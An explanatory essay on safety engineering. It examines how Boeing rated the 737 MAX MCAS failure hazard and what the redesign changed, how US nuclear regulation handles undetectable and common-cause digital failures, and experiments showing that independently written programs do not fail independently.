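The Ethiopian aircraft had no known sensor fault before take-off. The Ethiopian transport minister said its left sensor failed just after take-off, the country's news agency reported (ENA, 2022). The reading jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the other sensor's. Collins Aerospace, which makes the sensor, concluded that a bird had most likely snapped off the vane. The Ethiopian investigators declined to comment on that analysis because they had not attended the tests, according to Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*. Whatever the cause, a single false reading was enough for MCAS to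 begin lowering the nose.

### How Boeing arrived at "major"

Manufacturers rate a hazard by its effects, and those effects often depend on what the pilots do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded stabiliser movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It had also assumed they would immediately use the trim switches to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the memorised emergency procedure if the movement continued.

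JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), from a review panel of the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, sets out the timing behind this. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1°,

which a pilot should be able to overcome. A full 2.5° activation takes about nine seconds.

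On the Lion Air accident flight, the captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, but used the trim switches only after MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too small. The force needed on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft kept descending. Besides misjudging reaction time, Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would fully correct the trim after every activation.

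Boeing's simulator tests were unlikely to reveal this. Its engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a bad sensor, so the test pilots did not face the stick shaker or the conflicting speed and altitude readings that came with the real failure. The NTSB records that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the low-speed extension and kept the same rating, but KNKT found that no simulation had included the full 2.5° movement. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and decided that they would be no worse than a single activation, because the pilots would correct the trim each time.

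Boeing's analysis of combined failures missed the problem for a different reason. It considered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other. This combination was potentially catastrophic but required two independent failures, and Boeing calculated that it was rare enough to be acceptable. Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, because it believed it had already covered the worst case. With MCAS, a single false reading was far more dangerous than before, and it was also far more likely than the double failure.

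Boeing did give false activation the higher rating of "hazardous" in unusual flight conditions outside the normal range. To meet the 10<sup>-7</sup> limit for that rating, Boeing took credit for the aircraft being in those conditions only about one-thousandth of the time. The system itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours:

10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-4</sup> = 10<sup>-7</sup>.

This is looser than the 10<sup>-5</sup> limit for a major condition, so the higher rating added no numerical constraint. JATR observed that this approach was not standard in the industry. It understood the one-in-a-thousand figure as a way to choose flight tests, not as part of a safety calculation.

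KNKT argued that a hazardous rating in normal flight should have ruled out using a single sensor. Its own figures make this less certain. It estimated about one sensor failure per million hours, which would exceed the limit for a hazardous rating, but it based that estimate on one failure in a small fleet. It also reported 25 stick-shaker events, mostly from angle-of-attack sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one per 10 million hours. If that count is complete, a single sensor comes close to meeting the limit and may meet it. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a single sensor however reliable it was.

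### Boeing, the FAA and their critics

Boeing's main defence is that it followed the FAA's guidance and used the same assumptions on all its models. The NTSB agreed that the assumptions were consistent with the regulations and guidance. JATR found no studies that supported the guidance on reaction times, and traced the three-second figure to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight.

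The criticism of the FAA is fair, but it doesn't fully excuse Boeing. The guidance lets manufacturers assume a correct crew response partly on the condition that they design controls and warnings to minimise errors, and Boeing had not tested MCAS with the warnings a bad sensor would set off.

Boeing's engineers also did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the 767. JATR considered the two versions different enough that Boeing should have clearly pointed out the MAX version to the FAA. The sensors had not changed from the previous 737. Certification of a modified aircraft concentrates on the changes and whatever they affect, so the sensors received little attention even though they could affect a new function.

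The FAA at first retained the review of safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to the Boeing unit authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. JATR found that FAA staff knew of MCAS but had received the details in fragments. It believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

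After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure for uncommanded stabiliser movement. It presented this as an interim measure while Boeing worked on the software. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Statement of Michael Stumo*, Stumo (2020) criticised the agency for not grounding the aircraft. He cited an internal FAA assessment from December 2018 that projected at least 15 more crashes without a fix. The FAA says it grounded the fleet on 13 March 2019, after flight data and wreckage from Ethiopia indicated a link between the accidents (FAA, 2020).

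The interim order still depended on pilots. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and they could not correct it by hand, according to the preliminary report. They appear to have switched the motor back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS activated again.

Ethiopia's investigators, the EAIB, published their final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), nearly four years after the crash. The report attributes the accident to repeated MCAS commands caused by false sensor data, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The NTSB objected that the report should also have listed the crew's handling as a cause. The EAIB left the NTSB's comments out of the report, so the NTSB published them separately (NTSB, 2022).

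The crew's handling may well have contributed, but that does little to support the "major" rating, which depended on ordinary crews reliably responding correctly. Of the three crews these investigations describe facing a false activation, two lost the aircraft. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) argues that repeated activations gave MCAS unlimited authority and should have led to a "hazardous" rating. The accidents justify a rating of "catastrophic", one level higher.

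### What the redesign changed

The revised software compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle becomes high, and the software limits how far MCAS moves the stabiliser so that the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the column. Boeing said these changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from recurring.

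Comparing two sensors cannot identify which one is wrong, but it is enough here because MCAS can stay off when they disagree. The comparison offers less protection if both sensors are wrong in the same way, because their readings would still agree.

Boeing also made the disagreement alert work on every 737 MAX, as originally intended. Collins added an independent final check to its repair instructions for the sensor, and airlines had to test both sensors on each aircraft before it returned to service.

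The review also found that a very unlikely fault in the flight control computers would have required timely action by the pilots. Boeing added a monitor across the two computers to detect and stop false stabiliser commands. The FAA now required the aircraft to remain safe after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, without depending on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The original severity rating had been low because it assumed the crew would respond quickly enough.

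### What the latent-plus-one rule would have caught

Even if the 2024 rule had been in force when Boeing certified the MAX, it would not have applied if Boeing had still rated false activation as major. If Boeing had rated it as catastrophic, the design would have failed the older ban on single failures, and no one would have had to consider latent ones. The Ethiopian crash began with one evident failure. The Lion Air sensor was faulty before the flight, but MCAS could activate without a second failure.

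The latent-plus-one rule is more relevant to a design with two sensors. Suppose the comparison between them could fail silently, leaving MCAS to act on one sensor again, and that a false activation would be catastrophic. At KNKT's rough estimate of one sensor failure per million hours, such a design could meet the rule's limits if the manufacturer kept the chance of an undetected comparison failure at or below 1 in 1,000.

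This calculation is valid if the part that makes the comparison fails at random and a check can confirm that the part works. It would have been wrong for the original disagreement alert. An engineer would have entered a small probability that the alert had broken since its last check, but the alert was always missing on aircraft without the optional indicator, so the correct probability for those aircraft was 1.

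All of these protections depend on the severity rating, and so did the analysis that might have led Boeing to correct it. Manufacturers generally have to trace the effects of individual failures and build a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, only for conditions they have already rated hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing rated false MCAS activation as major, so it did neither. KNKT believed that tracing individual failures could have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

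JATR members recommended that the FAA examine every major hazard that relies mainly on the crew's response, to see whether it could be catastrophic. They also urged the agency to speed up its revision of 25.1309. Under the revised 2024 text, someone still has to recognise that a failure would be catastrophic.

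## Nuclear reactor protection: undetectable failures and shared software defects

A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors measurements such as pressure, temperature and power. If one leaves its safe range, the system inserts the control rods to shut the reactor down. Engineers call this shutdown a trip. Related systems start emergency cooling and seal the containment building. This equipment rarely has to act, so a flaw in it can stay hidden until an accident.

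US nuclear regulation deals with latent defects in two ways. If no routine test would reveal a particular hardware failure, the designer must assume it has already happened. If a defect could exist in every copy of a program, the designer must work out what the plant would do if all the copies failed together. Neither analysis requires an estimate of how likely the flaw is, whereas the latent-plus-one rule for airliners requires a probability for every latent failure.

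### Assuming that undetectable failures are already present

The detailed requirements come from standards published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). IEEE 603 sets criteria for safety systems, and IEEE 379 explains how to apply the single-failure criterion to their electrical and control equipment. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), most applications for new plants since May 1999 have had to meet the 1991 edition of IEEE 603.

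The criterion requires the safety system to do its job during a design basis event despite several kinds of failure at once. A design basis event is an accident or disturbance that the plant's designers must plan for. In September 2003, NRC staff listed the failures in slides attached to the transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 505th Meeting* (2003). The list includes "any single detectable failure" in the safety systems, all the failures it causes, and all the failures that cause the design basis event or result from it.

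*Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), a study for Canada's nuclear regulator, includes one condition that the slides omit. The system must also cope with "all identifiable but non-detectable failures", including those in parts that nobody tests. The 2014 edition of IEEE 379 has an annex of examples, according to its contents list (IEEE, 2014).

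A failure is detectable in this sense if a periodic test, an alarm or an abnormal reading would reveal it. It may still be latent for a while, for example if a pump breaks three weeks before its next test. The designer allows for one failure of that kind. An undetectable failure is worse because it can remain latent indefinitely. If a part fails about once in a million hours and is never checked, there is about a 30% chance that it will have failed by the end of 40 years. Assuming that it has failed is therefore much less pessimistic late in that period than on the first day.

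Under the NRC guidance, the designer first considers equipment that is not safety-grade or has not been qualified to withstand an earthquake or accident conditions. The analysis assumes that this equipment either works or fails, whichever would make matters worse. The designer then adds every failure that the accident would predictably cause, and finally one random failure anywhere in the safety system, either before the accident or at any time during it. In practice, as a committee member observed at the 2003 meeting, analysts try one failure after another until they find the worst.

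### Three channels and four

Suppose a reactor has several protection channels, each with its own pressure sensor and electronics, and shuts down when at least two of them signal a trip. Requiring signals from two channels prevents a single faulty sensor from shutting down a healthy plant.

A design with three channels can tolerate one ordinary failure. If one channel sticks at a normal reading, the other two still vote to trip. But if one channel contains an electrical contact that no test exercises, the designer has to assume that the contact has failed, which leaves two working channels. One more failure leaves a single vote, and the reactor keeps running. With a fourth channel, two would still vote to trip.

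| Channels | Channels lost to undetectable failures | Other channels lost | Votes left | Does the reactor trip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 random failure | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 random failure | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 1 random failure | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 1 random failure, 1 under repair | 1 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | No |

The fourth row is a reason to restrict repairs while the reactor is running. Basic and Vrbanic review guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency that operators should set a minimum amount of working equipment and a time limit for restoring it.

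In the last row, all four channels contain the same untested contact. The designer has to assume that all four have failed, so adding more identical channels would not help. The only solutions are to remove the contact or find a way to test it.

The criterion itself does not use probabilities, but they show how much protection a hidden failure removes. If each channel independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, the chance that at least two of three fail is about

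3 × (10<sup>-3</sup>)<sup>2</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup>.

If one of the three channels has already failed, both of the others must work, and the chance of no trip rises to about 2 × 10<sup>-3</sup>, more than 600 times higher. With four channels, the chance is about 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup> if none has already failed and 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> if one has. A four-channel system with one hidden failure is therefore about as reliable as a three-channel system with none.

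### What the criterion leaves out

Designers may exclude some failures from the analysis. IEEE 603 allows them to use a probabilistic assessment to eliminate failures that are "not credible". IEEE's *Correction Sheet* (1995) amended this passage, which had been printed with "probable" instead of "probabilistic". For example, designers assume that the reactor vessel will not break open. A member of the NRC's advisory committee gave a more worrying example in 2003, saying that in many old plants both emergency cooling systems draw their water through a single pipe, and the analysis leaves out a failure of that pipe. The chairman replied that nobody would design a plant that way today. The FAA is stricter and does not let manufacturers use a calculated probability to excuse a catastrophic single failure.

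Another committee member, Stephen Rosen, objected that serious accidents in every industry involve several things going wrong. At Three Mile Island, for example, workers had left valves closed on both emergency feedwater lines. The criterion is best understood as a minimum. NRC staff agreed that neither the criterion nor a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the frequency of accidents from many combinations of failures, replaces the other.

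The word "identifiable" is a more serious limit for software, because a designer cannot assume the presence of a programming error that nobody knows about. An untested contact appears on the drawings, so the designer can assume that it has failed.

The same meeting shows how poorly the criterion fitted design errors. Dana Powers, a committee member, asked whether a digital system has had a single failure if it meets its written requirements exactly but the requirements are wrong. David Zaprazny, who chaired the group that wrote the new edition of IEEE 379, answered that a design error could be a single failure. George Apostolakis, also on the committee, thought this was true only if the error affected one component. Later, a committee staff member pointed out that IEEE 379 specifically exempts design deficiencies from its treatment of common-cause failure. An NRC reviewer explained that the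 standard relied on quality control and surveillance to deal with them, and that a separate standard covered computers.

Apostolakis's doubt was reasonable, because the arithmetic for independent channels does not apply to an error that all four share. If a shared error had a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping every channel when an accident occurs, that chance would be 2,500 times the 4 × 10<sup>-9</sup> chance of failure calculated above for four sound channels.

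### The 1993 decision

Regulators worried about shared flaws before computers were used in control rooms. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such flaws, and in 1971 it listed them among the issues its general design criteria had not yet resolved. The NRC began receiving applications for digital protection systems in the 1970s, according to *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), a paper from the agency's executive director for operations to its commissioners.

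The commissioners set the policy on 21 July 1993, in response to staff paper SECY-93-087. They classified common-cause failures of digital systems as beyond the design basis, a category for accidents that are possible but regulators judged too unlikely to consider fully in the design. Single random failures are in the design basis because they are likely to happen during a plant's life. Placing digital common-cause failures beyond the design basis is awkward because, by the NRC's own account, traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely they are.

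Despite this classification, applicants still had to analyse each shared failure together with every event in the plant's accident analysis, but they could use realistic assumptions about conditions such as power, temperature and pressure instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing that function or a different function that would compensate. The backup did not have to be safety-grade. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that were unlikely to fail for the same reason as the digital system.

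### Asking whether the plant survives

*Branch Technical Position 7-19*, which the NRC revised for the ninth time in May 2024, is the agency's guidance to its staff on reviewing these analyses. The applicant can represent the digital system as blocks, such as a computer, a network or a software subroutine, each of whose internal failures can credibly be assumed not to spread beyond it. If several functions use the same block, a defect in it can disable all of them.

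The applicant then assumes that the shared blocks fail together during an accident, without having to specify the defect, and works out how the whole plant would respond. The NRC wants protection against defects that design analysis can identify and also against those it cannot, which the word "identifiable" leaves out of the single-failure criterion.

The analysis allows more lenient assumptions about backups. Reviewers may assume that blocks with a different design work as intended, including those that limit the damage. An applicant therefore does not have to consider the combination of a shared software defect and a hidden failure in the backup, which is the kind of combination that the latent-plus-one rule covers in airliners. The applicant must still show that a standby backup is reliable.

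A software defect can also make equipment act when it should not, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. The NRC treats this as something that could start an accident, and does not require the applicant to assume a second, unrelated accident at the same time. It warns that a partial response may be worse than none. If one part of the emergency cooling system starts by mistake and the displays wrongly show success, operators may take longer to understand the problem than if nothing had started.

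The depth of the review depends on what the system does. A reactor trip system needs a detailed analysis. The chiller that cools the control room needs a less detailed one, because the staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the reactor down if necessary.

### Ruling out a shared failure

An applicant can avoid part of the survival analysis by showing that a shared failure needs no further consideration. One way is to build diversity into the digital system itself, for example with different technologies, algorithms or sensors. Each diverse portion must be able to perform the safety function alone, and plant staff must test each one periodically. The portions must not depend on a shared power supply, memory, communication link, or engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could defeat the function.

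The condition about tools is sensible, since a faulty programming tool could put the same error into two programs written by different teams. But meeting all these conditions does not prove that the portions will fail independently, which has to be tested by experiment.

Another way is to test the device completely. This is acceptable only if the tests cover every mode of operation and every transition between modes. In detail, the NRC requires:

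- every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of inputs, except for unused inputs that the system can force to a defined safe state;
- for analogue inputs, every combination over the full operating range, including defined values above and below that range;
- every logic path that the device can execute, including paths that do not run in sequence;
- every functional change of state among all the modes of operation;
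- a check of all the outputs in every case against results established beforehand.

The tested system must accurately represent the one the plant will install, and the results must account for unwanted actions as well as missing ones.

Some simple devices can meet this standard. Take a device with ten on/off inputs and no memory, so that its outputs depend only on its present inputs. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations, and a technician could run them all in minutes. If the device also stores ten bits of information, it can be in 1,024 internal states, and testing every input combination in every state takes about a million tests. That is still easy if the tester can put the device into any state at will. With 64 stored bits, the number rises to

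2<sup>10</sup> × 2<sup>64</sup> = 2<sup>74</sup> ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>22</sup>,

which would take about 600,000 years at a billion tests a second. Sixty-four bits is enough to store one large number.

Analogue inputs also take a long time to test exhaustively. If a device converts each sensor reading into one of 4,096 levels, four sensors give 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> combinations. Testing each combination once would take about nine years at a million tests a second, and testing sequences of inputs would take even longer.

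The criterion is strict enough that passing it is strong evidence. But even complete testing would miss a mistake in the specification, as it would have on Ariane 5.

Applicants can also propose other defensive measures. The NRC's example is a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that puts equipment into a safe state, typically when a computer stops sending regular signals. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, suggested adding this example, and the agency agreed, according to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*. The timer is useful only if it doesn't depend on the software it monitors. It is good at detecting a frozen program, but it would probably miss one that keeps running and calculates the wrong answer.

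For less important systems, the NRC accepts a qualitative argument that failure is unlikely. The applicant can base this argument on the design, the quality of the development process and experience with the system in service. The NRC considers this method less rigorous and does not accept it for systems such as reactor trip.

### Backups and acceptable consequences

If a shared failure remains possible, the applicant can rely on something else in the plant to deal with it. Many plants already have a separate system for shutting the reactor down when the normal trip fails. An applicant may count that system as the backup after showing that it can respond to the same accidents and that the same defect could not disable both it and the normal trip. Otherwise, the applicant can install a new diverse system.

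Operators can also serve as the backup. The NRC expects a human factors evaluation to show that the manual action is feasible and reliable in the time available. Boeing did not run similarly realistic tests of its assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS. The manual controls must also bypass the fault, so designers should connect them downstream of any equipment that the software defect could affect.

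The last option is to do nothing more, if the applicant shows that the consequences are acceptable even assuming the digital system has failed. For disturbances that operators expect during the plant's life, the radiation released must not exceed 10% of the applicable dose guideline, and the boundary that holds the reactor's cooling water must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the release can reach the full guideline, but both the coolant boundary and the containment must hold.

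With this approach, engineers don't have to answer the hardest question about software, which is how many defects remain in it. This is possible because a reactor has physical barriers and other equipment whose behaviour engineers can analyse separately. If every protective function depended on the same program, assuming the program had failed would only show that the plant was unsafe.

### Risk arguments and the 2023 policy

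Under the 1993 policy, an applicant with an important system could not use a risk calculation to argue that a diverse backup was unnecessary. In August 2022, Dorman asked the commissioners to allow such arguments, saying that digital design processes and risk assessment methods had matured. The commissioners approved the change, with edits, on 25 May 2023. In *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, the memo that issued the new policy to NRC staff, Veil (2023) notes that the unchanged parts of the 1993 decision remained in effect.

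Under the new policy, the applicant must show that each shared failure is reasonably preventable, that something will limit its effects, or that it adds little risk. A diverse backup is required only if the failure adds significant risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate.

The commissioners allowed more flexibility on manual controls than their staff had recommended. The Nuclear Energy Institute had wanted to use risk arguments for these controls as well, but the staff considered this impractical because, without independent controls, nobody could operate the critical safety functions after a digital failure. The final policy still requires independent displays and controls in the main control room, but lets applicants propose a different approach if the plant's design is equally safe.

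To judge whether a shared failure adds little risk, the applicant can calculate the plant's risk with the probability of that failure set to 1 and again with it set to 0. The NRC considers the failure insignificant if the two results differ by less than one core-damage accident per million years and less than one large early release of radioactivity per 10 million years.

A simplified calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose the failed system would be needed once a year. To stay within the first limit, the plant's other defences would have to fail less than once in a million times:

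1 per year × 10<sup>-6</sup> = 10<sup>-6</sup> per year.

If the system were needed only once in 10,000 years, the other defences could fail up to one time in 100. A system that deals only with very rare accidents may therefore qualify easily, but one that responds to common disturbances will rarely qualify unless the plant has excellent backups. This resembles the airliner rule's exemption for designs that still meet their targets when a latent failure is assumed to be present.

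The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to assuming a probability of 1 for the shared failure. It argued that plants' fire risk models already contain pessimistic assumptions and that adding another could distort the results. It wanted applicants to be able to use justified best estimates. In the once-a-year example, if an applicant could assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of the shared failure, the other defences would be allowed to fail once in 1,000 times instead of once in a million.

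The NRC refused because it did not believe the available data and experience supported any best estimate. Reviewers can accept a pessimistic value below 1 if the applicant justifies it. Dorman had explained that existing risk models left out various hardware and software components of digital systems and could not be used to compare the benefits of different design techniques. For the most important systems, the staff would therefore not approve a calculation in which better design reduced the probability of a shared failure.

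The NRC has the better argument. A best estimate needs either a record of similar failures or a reliable way to infer the number of remaining errors from the quality of development, and the industry offered neither in its objection. The drawback of the NRC's position is that the calculation gives a carefully developed program the same probability as a careless one, so careful development counts only elsewhere in the review.

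### The case against more diverse systems

More broadly, the industry complains that diversity can be a poor use of money and attention. The Nuclear Energy Institute's draft *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) argues that separate diverse systems add complexity to a plant, increase operating and maintenance costs, divert resources from more important safety work, and address only some sources of common-cause failure. The Institute accepts diversity as a useful technique where engineering analysis supports it.

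Its alternative is a safety case. Engineers would search the design for commands that could be dangerous in particular circumstances, such as closing a valve when the reactor needs water. If the same dangerous command could occur in several redundant channels, they would treat it as a potential common-cause failure, look for its possible causes, and choose protections according to the risk. The safety case would have to show that they had identified the "credible and likely" sources of shared failure and adequately dealt with each.

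Parts of this criticism are persuasive. A second system has its own sensors, software and maintenance, so it adds new ways for equipment to fail or operate when it should not. A search for dangerous commands might also find an error in the requirements that two diverse systems would share. The Institute's statistical evidence is weaker. The Institute notes that the US industry's average core damage frequency fell by a factor of 10 between 1992 and 2020, and links this to the use of risk information. But core damage frequency is calculated from the same models that Dorman described as lacking detail on digital systems, so the improvement is weak evidence that plants can safely do without diverse backups.

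The NRC considers diversity necessary because nobody can ensure that a design is free of common-cause failures. An applicant who wants less diversity must therefore justify confidence that the design is correct and complete. The Institute thought this standard was too high, since even the traditional analysis of reactor accidents does not cover every possible event. It also objected to a draft requirement for independent confirmation. The final guidance omits that requirement and calls for a hazard analysis that is "sufficiently correct and complete", but does not define "sufficiently".

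A list of credible and likely causes is most useful for errors that engineers can imagine. A diverse backup can also help with errors nobody thought of, if the backup does not share them. Applicants have no validated way to measure how well a design meets that condition. The NRC has published a method for scoring a system's diversity, but it warns in its 2024 guidance that nobody has benchmarked the method and that a score alone cannot justify a design.

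## Whether independently built programs and models fail independently

The airliner rule's arithmetic is correct only if the two failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely. Suppose the calculated rate for a design is one catastrophe in a billion hours. If the active failure were a hundred times more likely in aircraft that already had the hidden failure, the true rate would be one in 10 million hours.

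Engineers have tried to achieve independence in software with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a voter accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will rarely be wrong on the same input. Some supporters also hoped to save money by using versions less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

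### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed.

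They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each student received 15 sample inputs with correct answers for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set of 200, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each version's 241 results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million inputs represented about 20 years of operation, if something unusual appeared on the radar every ten minutes.

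The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one would be expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

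Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so the shared failures did not come from students picking up the same habits at one university. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program also failed on every one of those inputs. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

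Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

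Programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each student's version, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times.

### The dispute over the experiment

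Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics thought the programming process was casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a more disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 versions, using a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed those versions, which included one of the critics, also found that they did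 not fail independently.

Avizienis and a colleague pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, and that UCLA had not reported a statistical test of independence. In their own experiment, many shared failures came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in completely different parts of the programs. Their answer is convincing because a voter compares the programs' outputs, not their faults.

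Another critic objected that Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as having failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. The critic argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, and that otherwise a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable.

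How much a second, independently built program helps depends on the application. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the system that moved the flaps and slats, and the crew could still land safely. In both cases, detecting a disagreement is nearly as good as getting the right answer. It is much less useful for controls an aircraft needs continuously.

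The experiment was limited in that the programs were no more than about 1,000 lines long and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson restricted their conclusion to the problem they had tested, but noted that the version by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

They also never claimed that N-version programming was useless. When they combined their versions in groups of three, the average failure rate fell to about 40 in a million, less than a tenth of the rate for a single version. With independent failures, it would have been about 1 in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, caution that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. A low average failure rate therefore doesn't justify a strong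 claim about a particular system.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so when one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, and the other programs are more likely to fail on it too.

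Their model starts with all the versions that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those versions that would fail on it. A project draws versions at random from this population, and the system receives random inputs. The average of θ over all inputs, E[θ], is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a random input.

Now take two versions that different teams wrote separately. On any particular input x, the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x), because the teams worked independently. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this square:

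P(both fail) = E[θ<sup>2</sup>] = E[θ]<sup>2</sup> + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both versions would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so on average, two versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely in real software.

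Suppose that on 1% of inputs a tenth of all possible versions would fail, and that no version fails on the other 99%. The chance that one version fails is

0.01 × 0.1 = 10<sup>-3</sup>,

and the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 10<sup>-4</sup>.

Assuming that the two versions fail independently gives a probability of 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup> = 10<sup>-6</sup> that both fail on the same input, which is a hundred times too low. If one version has failed on an input, the other has a 10% chance of failing on it too, instead of the 0.1% expected from its overall record. In the airliner rule's terms, this 10% is the residual probability.

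The result depends heavily on how concentrated the difficulty is. In all four rows of this table, a single version fails on 1 input in 1,000.

| Share of inputs that can cause a failure | θ on those inputs | Chance that both versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10<sup>-3</sup> |

In the last row, every possible version fails on the same inputs, as might happen if the specification were wrong, so a second version adds no protection. Tests of a single version would show the same failure rate in every row, so they could not distinguish between the rows.

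Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a voting system would need. With one plausible distribution of difficulty and an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below 10<sup>-9</sup> if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it would take 17. Adding versions can even do harm, because if most possible versions fail on some input, a larger vote is more likely to give the wrong result for that input.

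The distributions in these examples were hypothetical. Measuring θ would take many independently written versions of the same program, which no ordinary project has. The model therefore gives good reason to distrust the multiplication, but it does not provide a better number. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the reliability of the combined system itself.

### Making the versions different on purpose

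Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw on the same population of possible programs. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller considered teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] × E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

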